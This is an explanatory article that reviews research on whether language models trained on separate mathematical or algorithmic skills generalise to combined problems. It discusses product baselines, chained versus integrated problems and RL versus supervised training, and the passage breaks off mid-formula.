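# Does training on mathematical building blocks help language models solve new combined problems?

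## What a mathematical building block is and how transfer is tested

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate existing solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes the ones that end in the right answer more likely. Models that do mathematics now mostly write out their reasoning step by step before answering, using the steps already written to predict the next one.

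Because no training set can include every mathematical problem, developers want models to learn reusable operations and combine them to solve problems they weren't trained on. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Some find that learning the operations separately can be enough, others that models must also practise combining them, and others that separately learned skills rarely combine. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a combination and as a fair test.

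### From factorials to combinations

A building block, or atomic skill, is a single reusable operation or concept that a researcher can train and test alone. Many papers call it a primitive. One example is computing a factorial, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. Factorials are used to compute combinations, the number of ways to choose k things out of n, with the formula C(n,k) = n! / (k! × (n−k)!). This makes the factorial a helper concept, a block that other problems depend on. Splitting a number into its prime factors is another block, from a different part of mathematics.

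Finding how many times 2 divides C(20,10) is a compound problem, meaning that its solution needs two or more building blocks. The obvious route is to compute C(20,10) = 184,756 and then factor it as 2 × 2 × 46,189. Since 46,189 is odd, the answer is 2. A problem like this, where the result of one block is used in the next, is called a chained problem.

The number of factors of 2 in C(20, 10) can also be found without computing C(20, 10) or any factorial. The numbers from 1 to 20 include ten multiples of 2, five of 4, two of 8 and one of 16. Each of these contributes one more factor of 2, so 20! has 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18 of them. The same count for 10! gives 8. Since C(20, 10) = 20!/(10! × 10!), the answer is 18 − 8 − 8 = 2. This method merges the factorial formula with the idea of prime factors.

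For C(20,10), the choice of method is a matter of preference. C(1000,500) has 300 digits, and neither a person working by hand nor a model reasoning in text will get far by multiplying it out. Counting its factors of 2 still takes one line: 994 − 494 − 494 = 6. An integrated problem is a compound problem like this one, in which the solver has to merge the parts because applying them one after another does not lead to the answer. The wording of the question barely changes between 20 and 1000, so a paper that describes its test problems only by topic may not show whether they are integrated.

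Papers also differ widely in how much they count as one block. *How Does RL Post-Training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) treats one use of +, −, × or ÷ as an atomic skill. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole grade-school word problem as atomic, though solving one may take half a dozen of those operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses operations on data structures, such as inserting a value into a list. It represents each task as a dependency graph, in which every node is one use of a skill and every arrow carries an output to the node that uses it. A chain is a graph with a single path. Harder graphs branch and merge, so the solver has to use results from steps before the previous one.

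The graph is useful, but it does not separate chaining from integration. Computing 20! and 10! and dividing has the same branching shape as counting 18 and 8 and subtracting. The two differ in the operation at each node, and finding the right operation is the hard part. The distinction used here is closer to the one in *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose test problems require fusing skills instead of using them one after another.

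### The product baseline

Suppose a model solves part A with accuracy 0.9 and part B with accuracy 0.8. If its errors on the two are independent and joining them changes nothing else, it will get both right 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the time. A score of 0.72 on the chained pair therefore doesn't suggest that the model has trouble combining the parts, even though it is lower than the score on either part. A score of 0.50 would suggest trouble, because errors on the separate parts don't explain the additional drop of 0.22.

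*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) tests chained mathematics with Compositional GSM, which is built from 1,200 test problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each item joins two questions, and the answer to the first becomes a variable X in the second. The final answers are about as large as those in the original test, so bigger numbers can't explain a drop in score. The paper defines the reasoning gap as Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂, the score on the pairs minus a baseline, which is the product of the scores on the two sets of single questions. It mainly found that cheaper models that did about as well on GSM8K as larger models from the same family scored well below them on the pairs. It attributes the gaps to distraction by the extra text and mistakes on the second question.

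Grade-school problems no longer challenge strong models as they did in 2024, but the baseline is still in use. Xiao and Zhao (2025), in *From A and B to A+B*, found that a simple logical link between two problems significantly lowered the accuracy of the 14 models tested. *AgentCoMa* (2025) joined a commonsense step to an arithmetic step and reported a mean accuracy of 51% on the joined questions. The average gap was 29 points, and it was as large for reasoning models as for models tuned only to follow instructions. Motwani and colleagues chained GSM8K problems, and *R-Horizon* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on chains of up to 16 harder problems. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) applied the idea to agents that make long sequences of dependent software calls. For the *R-Horizon* rows below, the prediction is the model's single-problem score raised to the fifth power.

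| Source | Model | Chain | Predicted by the product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | 2 GSM8K problems | 68.5% | 35.1% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct | 3 GSM8K problems | 56.7% | 20.1% |
| *R-Horizon* | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 problems, AIME 2025 | about 51% | 24.6% |
| *R-Horizon* | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 problems, AIME 2025 | about 67% | 29.2% |
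| *R-Horizon* | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 problems, AIME 2024 | about 72% | 69.2% |
| *APIFlow-Bench* | GPT-5.5 | 20 software steps | about 35% | 72.7% |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scores almost the same on single problems from the two years (93.7% and 92.3%), but it scores close to the predicted level on one set of chains and 38 points below it on the other. The gap between a model's predicted and actual scores can therefore vary from test to test, so one test is not enough to measure it.

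Motwani and colleagues account for the shortfall by adding a reliability factor, σⱼ, for position j in the chain. If p is the accuracy on a single problem, the chance of still being right after step j is sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁, and independent errors correspond to σⱼ = 1. For their 3-billion-parameter model, the accuracy on pairs gives σ₂ ≈ 0.51, so after solving the first problem correctly, the model solves the second about half as often as it would on its own. They suggest that σ reflects skills such as keeping track of intermediate values. That may be right, but σ covers everything that p doesn't explain, including any other errors that arise in a long prompt.

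One such thing is crowding, where several tasks share one prompt. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) used only tasks that a model had solved three times out of three, then asked the model to solve several unrelated ones in a single prompt. Accuracy still fell on six of the eight datasets, and the two exceptions needed little reasoning. Even Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 points on graduate-level science questions when ten shared a prompt. The number of reasoning tokens per task shrank roughly as a power of the list's length, with a median exponent of −0.54, so each task in a list of ten got about 29% of its usual reasoning. Tasks that needed long reasoning were the first to fail.

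In any row of the table where the score falls below the product, the model may have reasoned less about each problem rather than failed to combine them. *R-Horizon*'s count of error types fits this explanation: as chains grew, mistakes within individual problems became much more common, while mistakes in passing answers along stayed fairly rare. A better baseline would be the model's score on the same problems in one prompt without the link. Only the further drop when the link is added would then be attributed to combining.

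The last row shows an error in the other direction. GPT-5.5 passes 94.9% of the software steps on their own. At that rate, twenty independent steps would all succeed about 35% of the time, but it completed 72.7% of the chains. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the difference partly to real competence and partly to grading. A chain has to pass the checks on its last step and on the earlier results that later steps depend on, and an agent can skip the rest. Multiplying the success rates of all the steps suits a test that grades every step, as *R-Horizon* does.

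Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, use an experiment instead of the arithmetic. A stronger model breaks each problem into milestones. The model under test tries each milestone separately, then tries the whole problem with no help, with the list of milestones, and with the milestones plus their answers. Across 354 competition-style problems and six models of 8 to 671 billion parameters, the models solved every milestone separately but never solved the whole problem, even when given the milestone answers, on 33–48% of the problems. Removing suspected grading and formatting errors lowered the range to 24–37%.

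That measures the failure at issue, solving the parts but not the whole, more directly than the product does. Two features of the design may make this "composition gap" look larger than it is. A milestone counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of eight attempts. The final step, which combines the milestones, is never tested separately, because showing it would give the answer away. Some of the gap could therefore come from a hard last step that the model cannot do under any conditions.

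### What a sound transfer experiment needs

A product baseline shows how well a finished model handles combined problems. To show what the training did, a transfer experiment needs a model that has mastered both parts, a combination absent from training, a comparison with equal training effort, and a measurement of what the model could do before training.

Tests of transfer need to check first that the model has mastered each building block. If a model cannot count the 2s in 20!, its failure on C(20,10) doesn't show whether it can combine skills. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of chained facts, uses an "atomic gate" that keeps only the cases where the model reliably knows every part. The gate removed all three pretrained-only models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, because fewer than five of their cases survived at any chain length. Without the gate, their missing knowledge would have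 been counted as a failure to reason. The threshold for mastery is a judgement call. Li and colleagues require three successes out of three, while Wang and colleagues require one out of eight. A model that solves each of two parts one time in eight should be expected to solve both about one time in sixty-four.

Keeping the tested combination out of training takes more than deleting the test questions. Park and colleagues use Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. To withhold the pattern A/B + C, they also had to remove the four-number patterns that derive from it, such as A/B + C + D, because training on any of those would have taught the model the withheld pattern. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 made-up operations on strings of letters. The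 prompts name the operations without defining them, so the model must have learned each one in training. A combination counts as unseen only if it appears in neither the SFT data nor the RL data.

Ordinary mathematics offers no such guarantee that a problem is new to the model. Counting the 2s in a binomial coefficient is a standard exercise in number theory, and any large pretraining corpus will contain many examples of it. A model that answers 18 − 8 − 8 may be recalling the trick. Much of the careful work therefore uses puzzles and invented functions, which leaves some uncertainty about how well its results carry over to real mathematics.

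Equal effort is hard to define. He and colleagues train one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of five to ten operations. Both copies get the same number of RL steps, so the second applies the skills many times more often. Motwani and colleagues instead hold training compute equal across their comparisons. Either choice can affect the result. A careful experiment also checks that both copies end up about equally good at the single parts, so that extra practice on the parts cannot explain a difference on the compound problems.

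In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two abilities before any further training. The first is whether the model can already produce a complete solution if it gets enough tries. Researchers report this as pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled attempts. The second is whether the model can carry out each part when the combining is done for it. If the model already produces complete solutions at large k, a later gain may only mean that training made a rare success common. A later success is much better evidence that the model learned to combine the parts if it could already carry out each one but never produced a complete solution.

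A model can succeed on pass@k by guessing. In the running example, the number of factors of 2 in C(n,k) is nearly always a small whole number, so a model that guesses will hit it within a few dozen attempts. Qu's protocol therefore includes checking the reasoning behind a sample of the correct answers. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids the problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar of symbol rewrites, where the researchers know the whole pretraining distribution and can inspect every step the model writes. The drawback is that this setting contains only symbol rewrites.

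### Longer problems and new combinations

Compositional generalisation means solving unseen combinations of skills that the model learned separately or in other combinations. Length generalisation means solving longer instances of a structure already in the training data. Papers often conflate the two, and Park and colleagues designed their Countdown study to separate them. If a model trains on puzzles with three and four numbers, testing it on puzzles with five and six numbers mostly measures length generalisation. Withholding one pattern from that training and then testing the pattern on puzzles of the same sizes measures compositional generalisation.

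Park and colleagues also found that the usual way of generating such puzzles would have obscured the result, because the average score would mostly reflect easy addition. A random generator can produce the sum A + B + C + D in 120 ways but A/(B − C/D) in one, and the common rule that targets must be whole numbers from 1 to 99 makes each multiplication or division about ten times less likely to survive. They instead picked the pattern first and the numbers second, which gives each pattern nearly equal weight.

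This distinction changes how to interpret some headline results. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on chains of two problems scored 69.4% on chains of three at 4 billion parameters, against 40.3% for models trained on single problems. At 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. The paper interprets this as consistent with compositional generalisation across depths. By Park's definition it is closer to length generalisation, because the models had already practised passing an answer from one problem to the next and only had to do it once more. The gain is real, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could combine two methods it had only seen separately.

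The C(n,k) example contains both kinds. A model that has learned to count the factors of 2 in C(20,10) by subtraction and then handles C(1000,500) has generalised in length. A model that has learned only to compute the number and then factor it will succeed on C(20,10) and fail on C(1000,500), and its accuracy would decline with size much like that of a model that loses its place in a long calculation. Only the written solutions would show that the larger problem called for a different method.

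## The view that learning the parts can be enough

Some researchers expect a model that has mastered the building blocks to solve combinations it hasn't seen, as long as it learned the blocks in a form that lets one connect to the next. Written-out reasoning makes this plausible. For example, once a model has written down the value of C(20,10), finding its factors of 2 is an ordinary factoring exercise, even if the model has never done both steps in one problem.

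Yao and colleagues (2026) make this argument for chain-of-thought (CoT) training, in which the training examples include the reasoning steps as well as the answer, in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. They argue that models trained this way can combine skills they already have, while models trained on answers alone fail on unseen combinations. They also found that the CoT-trained models worked out intermediate results in earlier layers than the answer-only models did, which left the later layers free for the next step.

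The view also matters because, if it is right, people could write far fewer training solutions. Writing them for a hundred separate skills is manageable, but those skills make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### Algebra drills and word problems

Gorceix, Le Chenadec and colleagues at J.P. Morgan's AI research group ran an early test in *Learning Mathematical Rules with Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B Instruct on generated examples that resemble algebra textbook drills and include no word problems. They then tested it on word problems that need the drilled rules. Each problem requires turning a story into an equation and then solving it. They chose problems for which the original model could already write the equation but struggled to solve it.

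One problem describes a square pool with side x and a rectangular pool measuring 1 by x, which together cover 2 square metres, so x² + x = 2. The original model usually found this equation but then factorised it incorrectly. The fine-tuned model computed the discriminant, 1² + 4 × 2 = 9, as in its training exercises, and took the positive root, x = 1.

| Word problems | Drilled rules (number of examples) | Before | After |
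|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown side length from a total area | Quadratic equations (200,000), simplifying expressions (100,000), manipulating one equation (100,000) | 8–14% | 35–39% |
| Two to five resistors in series | Isolating a variable in a = b × (c + d + …) (50,000) | 81–100% | 100% |
| Two to five resistors in parallel | Isolating a variable in a = b / (1/c + 1/d + …) (50,000) | 8–58% | 35–73% |
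| Price of a fruit, two kinds of fruit | Linear equations (150,000), simplifying expressions (150,000) | 19% | 35% |
| Price of a fruit, three kinds of fruit | The same | 0% | 13% |

They trained a separate model for pools, resistors and fruit. To keep each model from forgetting its general abilities, they mixed in examples from Orca, a general collection of questions with explained answers. They used 250,000 examples for pools, 25,000 for resistors and 150,000 for fruit. GSM8K scores rose slightly from 64.1% in all three cases.

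The models applied a drilled rule inside a story, although the drills contained no stories. This is weaker evidence about combining skills, because the original model could already turn the story into an equation and try to solve it. Training improved one weak step in that process. The prompts also included three worked word problems, so both the original and the fine-tuned model saw examples of the two steps joined.

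The drills also had to match the test closely. When the drills put fractions over a common denominator, the model failed on the parallel resistors. It also failed when the drills used A/B and the test used A × 1/B. For the quadratics, the first drills used a wide range of positive and negative coefficients, and the model kept miscalculating the discriminant. Gorceix and colleagues fixed this by restricting the drills to the signs that occur in the pool problems. Finding the "form that lets the parts connect" therefore depended partly on knowing the test in advance. A study by He and colleagues drilled formal data-structure tasks, then presented the same kinds of task in everyday language, and found only modest gains over the base model.

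In another experiment, Gorceix and colleagues taught Llama-2 7B Chat single steps of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. A loop then called the model repeatedly, each time giving it the previous result as a new question. The model got 88.5% of steps right on systems of one to five variables. Their worked example with two variables takes four steps, so at that rate, if errors were independent, the model would solve about 61% of such systems. The model didn't need to learn how to combine steps, because the loop gave it each one as a separate problem.

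### Solutions that can follow one another

Without such a loop, a model may never get to the second step. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, found that a model fine-tuned on solutions that each use a single skill typically writes out the reasoning for only one skill when a problem needs two. To address this, they changed the format of the training examples but kept the skills separate.

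In some examples, the researchers insert random letters between the question and the solution, with tags that mark the letters as an earlier piece of reasoning. In other examples, the solution directly follows the question. The model therefore practises each skill both as a first step and as a later one, without ever seeing two skills together. At test time, the researchers add the tag for a first step and let the model write, then add the tag for the final step and let it write again.

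Random letters worked better as filler than realistic text. On three combined tasks, the average score was 78.0% with random letters and 40.3% with a real solution to another problem of the same type. Yin and colleagues suspect that realistic filler teaches the model to copy what comes before.

The tasks are simple but unusual, so the model is less likely to have seen the combinations in pretraining. One skill is finding the letter that follows the last letter of a string. Another is multiplying a letter's ASCII code, the number that represents it in a computer, by a given number. The combined question requires both skills. For a string ending in c and a multiplier of 2, the next letter is d, its code is 100, and the answer is 200. The third skill is joining particular letters from several words. The models learned each skill from 100 examples, or 500 for joining letters.

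The table compares models trained on both skills at once, using either ordinary solutions or solutions in the new "composable" format. The product column shows the scores of models trained on one skill each in the composable format, multiplied together.

| Model | Combination | Predicted by the product | Ordinary solutions | Composable solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Next letter, then multiply | 99% | 3.6% | 96.3% |
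| Qwen2.5-7B | Join letters, then next letter | 77% | 60.9% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Join letters, then multiply | 77% | 72.1% | 74.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Next letter, then multiply | 82% | 5.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Join letters, then next letter | 73% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Join letters, then multiply | 66% | 0.0% | 3.1% |

The top row is the best evidence for this view in these studies. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect at both skills but almost never combined them. Changing the format of the training solutions, without adding combined examples, brought its accuracy within three points of the product. The share of its answers that contained both kinds of reasoning rose from 0% with ordinary solutions to 98.9% with composable ones.

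The other rows are less favourable. On the two tasks that involve joining letters, Qwen2.5-7B combined the skills fairly well without the composable format, which added only about two points. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, scored between 77% and 95% on the separate skills but still failed most of the combinations. The format's effect also depended on how the researchers put the skills into one model. When they trained a separate model for each skill and averaged the changes to the weights, the format lowered Qwen's score on joining letters and finding the next letter from 54.8% to 19.2%.

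All of these string tasks are chained problems, and the test procedure does some of the combining. Yin and colleagues assume that the number of skills a problem needs is known, and the second tag in effect prompts the model to take another step. The model still has to pick the right skill for each step. Its mistakes included repeating one skill, stopping after the first and using the two in the wrong order. Picking also gets harder as the model learns more skills. Merging in a third skill that the problem didn't need lowered the merged Qwen model's score on the top-row task from 95.4% to 75.9%.

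Yin and colleagues then tried the method on real mathematics, using the MATH dataset of competition problems. For each of seven subjects, such as algebra and geometry, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 100 to 400 problems, each written to exercise one skill. Models trained on the composable format scored 46.5% overall, 4.3 points above the base model with worked examples in its prompt and 1.9 points above fine-tuning on ordinary solutions. More than half of the gain over the base model came from ordinary fine-tuning on single-skill problems. The format beat ordinary solutions by 4.5 points in intermediate algebra but trailed them by 2 in precalculus. It was 2.9 points ahead on problems needing four skills and slightly behind on problems needing five.

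They warn that this is not a controlled test of combining skills. The skills overlap (algebra has both "algebraic manipulation" and "algebraic expression"), and the model may have seen the same combinations in pretraining. The procedure also required the number of skills in each test problem, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, had labelled the problems with their skills. The gain of 1.9 points is encouraging for the method, but it is weak evidence that models can combine mathematical skills they learned separately.

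### Bouncing balls

A larger jump came from code. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) created a graded version of a popular informal test of coding models, which asks for a program that shows a ball bouncing inside a rotating shape. In the graded version, the model writes a function that computes the ball's position at any given time, and it earns a reward only if the function passes every test.

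In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with RL on 6,000 easy problems of six types. Each type adds one complication: a spinning ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers or several balls. For about 200 steps the model received almost no reward, then its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70%. It also solved 60–70% of problems that paired complications it had never seen together, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none before training.

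The result looks very different from that of *OMEGA*, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author, in which models were weak at combining mathematical skills they had learned separately. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of combination required. In code it is structural, they argue, because the model can merge modules of a simulation, while mathematics more often requires a strategic combination, in which the solver has to invent a new reasoning step.

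The effect of gravity is not an input to the movement of the container, so the simulations aren't chained problems. A program that advances time in small steps handles the two separately, although the task looks integrated because both have to operate in the same program. At every step, the program moves the walls, updates the ball's velocity and checks for contact. Adding gravity changes only one line.

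The same problem becomes strategic if the program has to compute the exact time of the next collision. With a fixed wall and no gravity, this takes a linear equation. Gravity makes the equation quadratic. If the wall also moves along a sine curve, no standard formula gives the answer, and the solver needs a different method. The prompts in the study encouraged exact formulas but allowed stepping where a collision required it. Whether a combination is structural therefore depends on the method as well as the subject, just as counting the factors of 2 in C(1000,500) is easy with some methods and impractical with others.

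The rise from near zero on the pairs also needs careful interpretation, because the model started near zero on the single complications too. After training, it solved 70–85% of new easy problems with one complication. Multiplying two such scores gives 49–72%, so its 60–70% on the pairs is about what one would expect from its scores on the parts. The model seems to have lost little in combining them, which supports the view. However, the size of the rise mostly reflects how much better the model became at the parts. All six types need reliable code for collisions, so learning to write it would raise every score, including those on the pairs.

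It is also unclear how much the model could do beforehand. It could already solve some of the easy single-complication problems, which is why Sun and colleagues could use an all-or-nothing reward from the start. A near-zero average on the pairs doesn't rule out occasional success, since a model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries.

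Transfer shrank as the problems became less like those in the training set. When problems had a single complication but smaller containers and faster balls, the model solved 15–50% of the medium ones and under 10% of the hard ones. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems whose starting conditions make the ball repeat its path exactly, which require the solver to notice the regularity.

The same study contains a stricter test of learning something new, using Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues rewrote the game in a new programming notation. On puzzles that ask whether a tape contains a given sequence of colours, the model initially solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. They trained it on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate types of similar difficulty, and finally on the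 target puzzles themselves. One intermediate type involved matching patterns of colours, and the other involved reading the colours as a binary number and comparing it with a threshold. The model that had practised patterns nearly mastered the target puzzles, while the one that had practised numbers still scored low. Because the last stage used the target puzzles, the result does not show that the model can solve unseen combinations, but it does support the view's condition that earlier skills help when their form fits the later problem.

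### When the parts are there and the combination fails

A model that has learned each part well can still fail when it has to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used facts about invented people, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer questions from facts it had memorised, and separately from facts given in the prompt. The combined questions required both skills. For example, to find the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new editor, the model might read the editor's name in the prompt and recall who the partner is.

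| Fine-tuned on | Chains of relations seen in training | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an unfamiliar relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two parts separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

Each part involved chains of two to five facts, so the model had practised passing an answer from one step to the next, but not switching between memory and the prompt partway through. This may explain the low scores, though the study did not test it directly. When a question used a relation absent from the training questions, the model trained on the parts did slightly better than the model trained on combined questions, which mostly failed. It was still right only about a quarter of the time.

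Qu's measurements of the separate parts and of complete solutions suggest in advance when training on the parts alone should work. If the model lacks a part, teaching that part removes the obstacle, as it did for Llama-3 with quadratic equations. If the model can carry out every part but hardly ever produces a complete solution, Qu calls the problem composition-limited, and more training on the parts does not address it. This was the case for Qwen2.5-7B on the letter-and-multiplication task, where the composable format helped overcome this problem without combined examples.

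In Qu's own experiments, on artificial tasks with three small models, RL often failed to get models out of that position. Models that carried out every part reliably could fail to improve if none of their attempts was a complete solution, because there was then nothing to reward. A modest amount of supervised training on combined examples was enough to make RL work. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* likewise found that its models needed training on combinations of the parts before they could combine them in new ways.

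## The view that combining must itself be practised

Other researchers agree that a model needs the building blocks, but they expect it to learn to combine them only from problems that require combining them. They see combining as a separate skill, in which the solver has to notice that a problem has several parts, do them in a workable order and carry each result to the step that needs it. A model practises this skill in compound training, on problems that already combine blocks, but not in isolated training, on one block at a time. These researchers expect practice on some combinations to carry over to others, so the model doesn't need to practise every one.

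### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this prediction on skills that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by deleting the vowels, reversing the order or collapsing repeated letters. They gave each function a meaningless name, such as func_16, so that a model couldn't guess from the name what the function does.

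In the first stage, the researchers taught all 25 functions, one at a time, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model read each function's definition and worked out the result for short strings. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples. After that, the model had to recall what each function does from its name alone.

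For the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two groups and trained copies of the model on problems built only from the first group. One copy practised single functions with RL. Another practised pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), where the inner function's output is the outer function's input. The reward depended only on the final string. A third copy practised the same pairs by imitation, generating solutions and training on the correct ones over several rounds. The test problems used the second group of functions, which the models had learned individually but never practised in pairs.

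| Second-stage training | New pairs | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25% | near zero |
| Imitation of correct solutions to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first copy solved about 90% of new single-function problems. If its errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs, so the shortfall is far too large to be explained by errors on single functions. The copy trained with RL on pairs also solved about 15% of problems with four functions. The low scores for imitation mean that compound problems were not enough by themselves and that the training method also mattered.

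The result for pairs is the clearest evidence of compositional generalisation here, because the test functions had never appeared together in training. The scores for three and four functions also depend on length generalisation.

Yuan and colleagues also used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the models' answers to three-function problems by type of failure. Before practice on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, for instance by handling one function and stopping. More than 35% misread how the functions fitted together. RL on single functions and imitation of pairs left this pattern almost unchanged. After RL on pairs, no answer ignored the nesting, and the most common failure (55%) was a mistake in applying one of the functions. The earlier pattern resembles the failure that Yin and colleagues found, in which the model had learned the parts but didn't attempt the whole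 problem.

The gain from RL also holds up under one of the checks that Qu recommends. On problems with five functions, a copy of the first-stage model trained with RL on single functions and pairs led the original by 4 points with one attempt per problem and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. If RL had only made rare successes common, the lead would have shrunk as the number of attempts grew. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, likewise found that RL enabled a model pretrained on chains of elementary symbol rewrites to solve held-out problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when it was given many more attempts.

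The lead did shrink on pairs, however. The first-stage model could already solve many pairs if it had enough tries, and those successes gave RL something to reward. This may be why Yuan and colleagues could start RL on pairs straight after isolated training, while some of Qu's models got stuck. But in a similar experiment in *Select and Improve* (2026), RL made models better at longer chains only if the supervised stage had already included some chained problems.

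### From strings to number puzzles

Collecting compound problems for every subject would take a lot of work, so it matters whether practice in one subject helps in another. Yuan and colleagues went back to the first stage and also taught the model the basic skills of Countdown, the number puzzle that Park and colleagues used. The RL stage again contained only string problems. They then tested the model on larger Countdown puzzles, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14).

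| Countdown basics | RL on strings | Three-number puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | about 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | about 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | complete failure |

On puzzles with four numbers, the copy that had practised pairs solved about 6%, and the others solved almost none. Practice at joining string functions therefore roughly doubled the score on number puzzles, but only for a model that had learned the parts of the puzzle.

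It is unclear what carried over from the string problems to Countdown. A string problem states the order of the operations, while a Countdown player has to search for one, so skill at reading nested functions would help little. A general habit of working through several steps before answering would fit both the Countdown gain and the change in the types of error. But the experiment doesn't isolate such a habit, and a model that fails 65% of three-number puzzles has not learned to combine arithmetic operations reliably.

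### Chains, switches and branches

A nested pair is about the simplest compound problem. He and colleagues used their two copies of a model, one trained with RL on single operations and the other on sequences of them, to test how the value of compound training changes as the structure gets harder. Their tasks covered five kinds of data structure, including lists, search trees and heaps. An atomic task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound task, the model must apply several operations in order and report only the final state.

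The main model that He and colleagues used was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained both copies on problems of length 5 to 10. Length is the starting size of the structure and, for compound tasks, also the number of operations. They then tested the copies at lengths up to 30, with three kinds of dependency.

The easiest kind of compound task repeats one skill, with one insertion after another. Training on isolated skills helped a little on these tasks, and training on compound tasks helped more. Accuracy still fell much faster on compound tasks than on atomic ones as problems got longer, because one early mistake corrupts everything after it.

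The next kind of problem mixes insertions and deletions at random, so the model has to switch skills and apply each one to the result of the other. Isolated training gave little or no gain over the original model, however many switches a problem contained. Compound training gave a clear gain and left the model about as good at single operations as the copy trained only on those. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

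For the hardest kind, in which the work branches and merges, they used segment trees. A segment tree stores a summary of a list, of each half of the list, of each half of those halves, and so on down to single numbers. Each summary contains four numbers: the total, the largest sum of a run starting at the left end, the largest sum of a run ending at the right end, and the largest sum of any run.

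In the list 3, −1, 4, −5, the left half has the summary [2, 3, 2, 3] and the right half has [−1, 4, −1, 4]. The best run in the whole list crosses the middle, so the solver finds its sum by adding the left half's third entry to the right half's second entry, which gives 2 + 4 = 6, the same as 3 − 1 + 4. In a written solution, the left summary comes before all the work on the right half, so the solver has to go back for it, and in a long list it may be hundreds of words away.

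All the copies were almost perfect at the individual operations, such as merging two given summaries. On whole trees, the copy with isolated training was barely better than the original model, and its accuracy soon fell to near zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length. This is the strongest case for the view, because the model already had the individual skills and practising them more barely helped it combine them. But a segment tree is not an integrated problem, because the recipe specifies which operations to use.

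Compound training also didn't give the model skills it lacked. After training on search trees, the model improved only slightly on KD-trees, which store points in a plane and require an extra operation that splits the points along a chosen direction. Training on KD-trees directly helped much more.

He and colleagues also ran a small pilot with software tools, training each copy of the model on 300 examples. Training on requests that need one function call carried over poorly to requests that need several, while training on requests that need several calls worked for both. The calls in a multi-call request are often independent, like looking up the weather in several cities, so there may be no result to pass from one call to the next. The copy trained on single calls may just have learned to stop after one.

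### Why good parts can make a poor whole

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with two mechanisms, one of which is error compounding. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes all ten steps of a dependent chain correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

That drop is no larger than the product baseline predicts, but it shows that single-step accuracy is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. A second model that gets 99% of steps right would complete about 90% of the ten-step tasks, so the two models are 4 points apart on single steps but 30 points apart on the full tasks. He and colleagues found their two copies about equally good at single operations, but a small difference in step accuracy could still have accounted for part of the gap on long tasks.

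The other mechanism, coverage shift, is specific to combining. The steps that arise inside a long problem may differ from those in isolated practice. He and colleagues describe each step by its context, meaning the operation and its input, and prove an upper limit on the chance of failure for a task of T steps:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε
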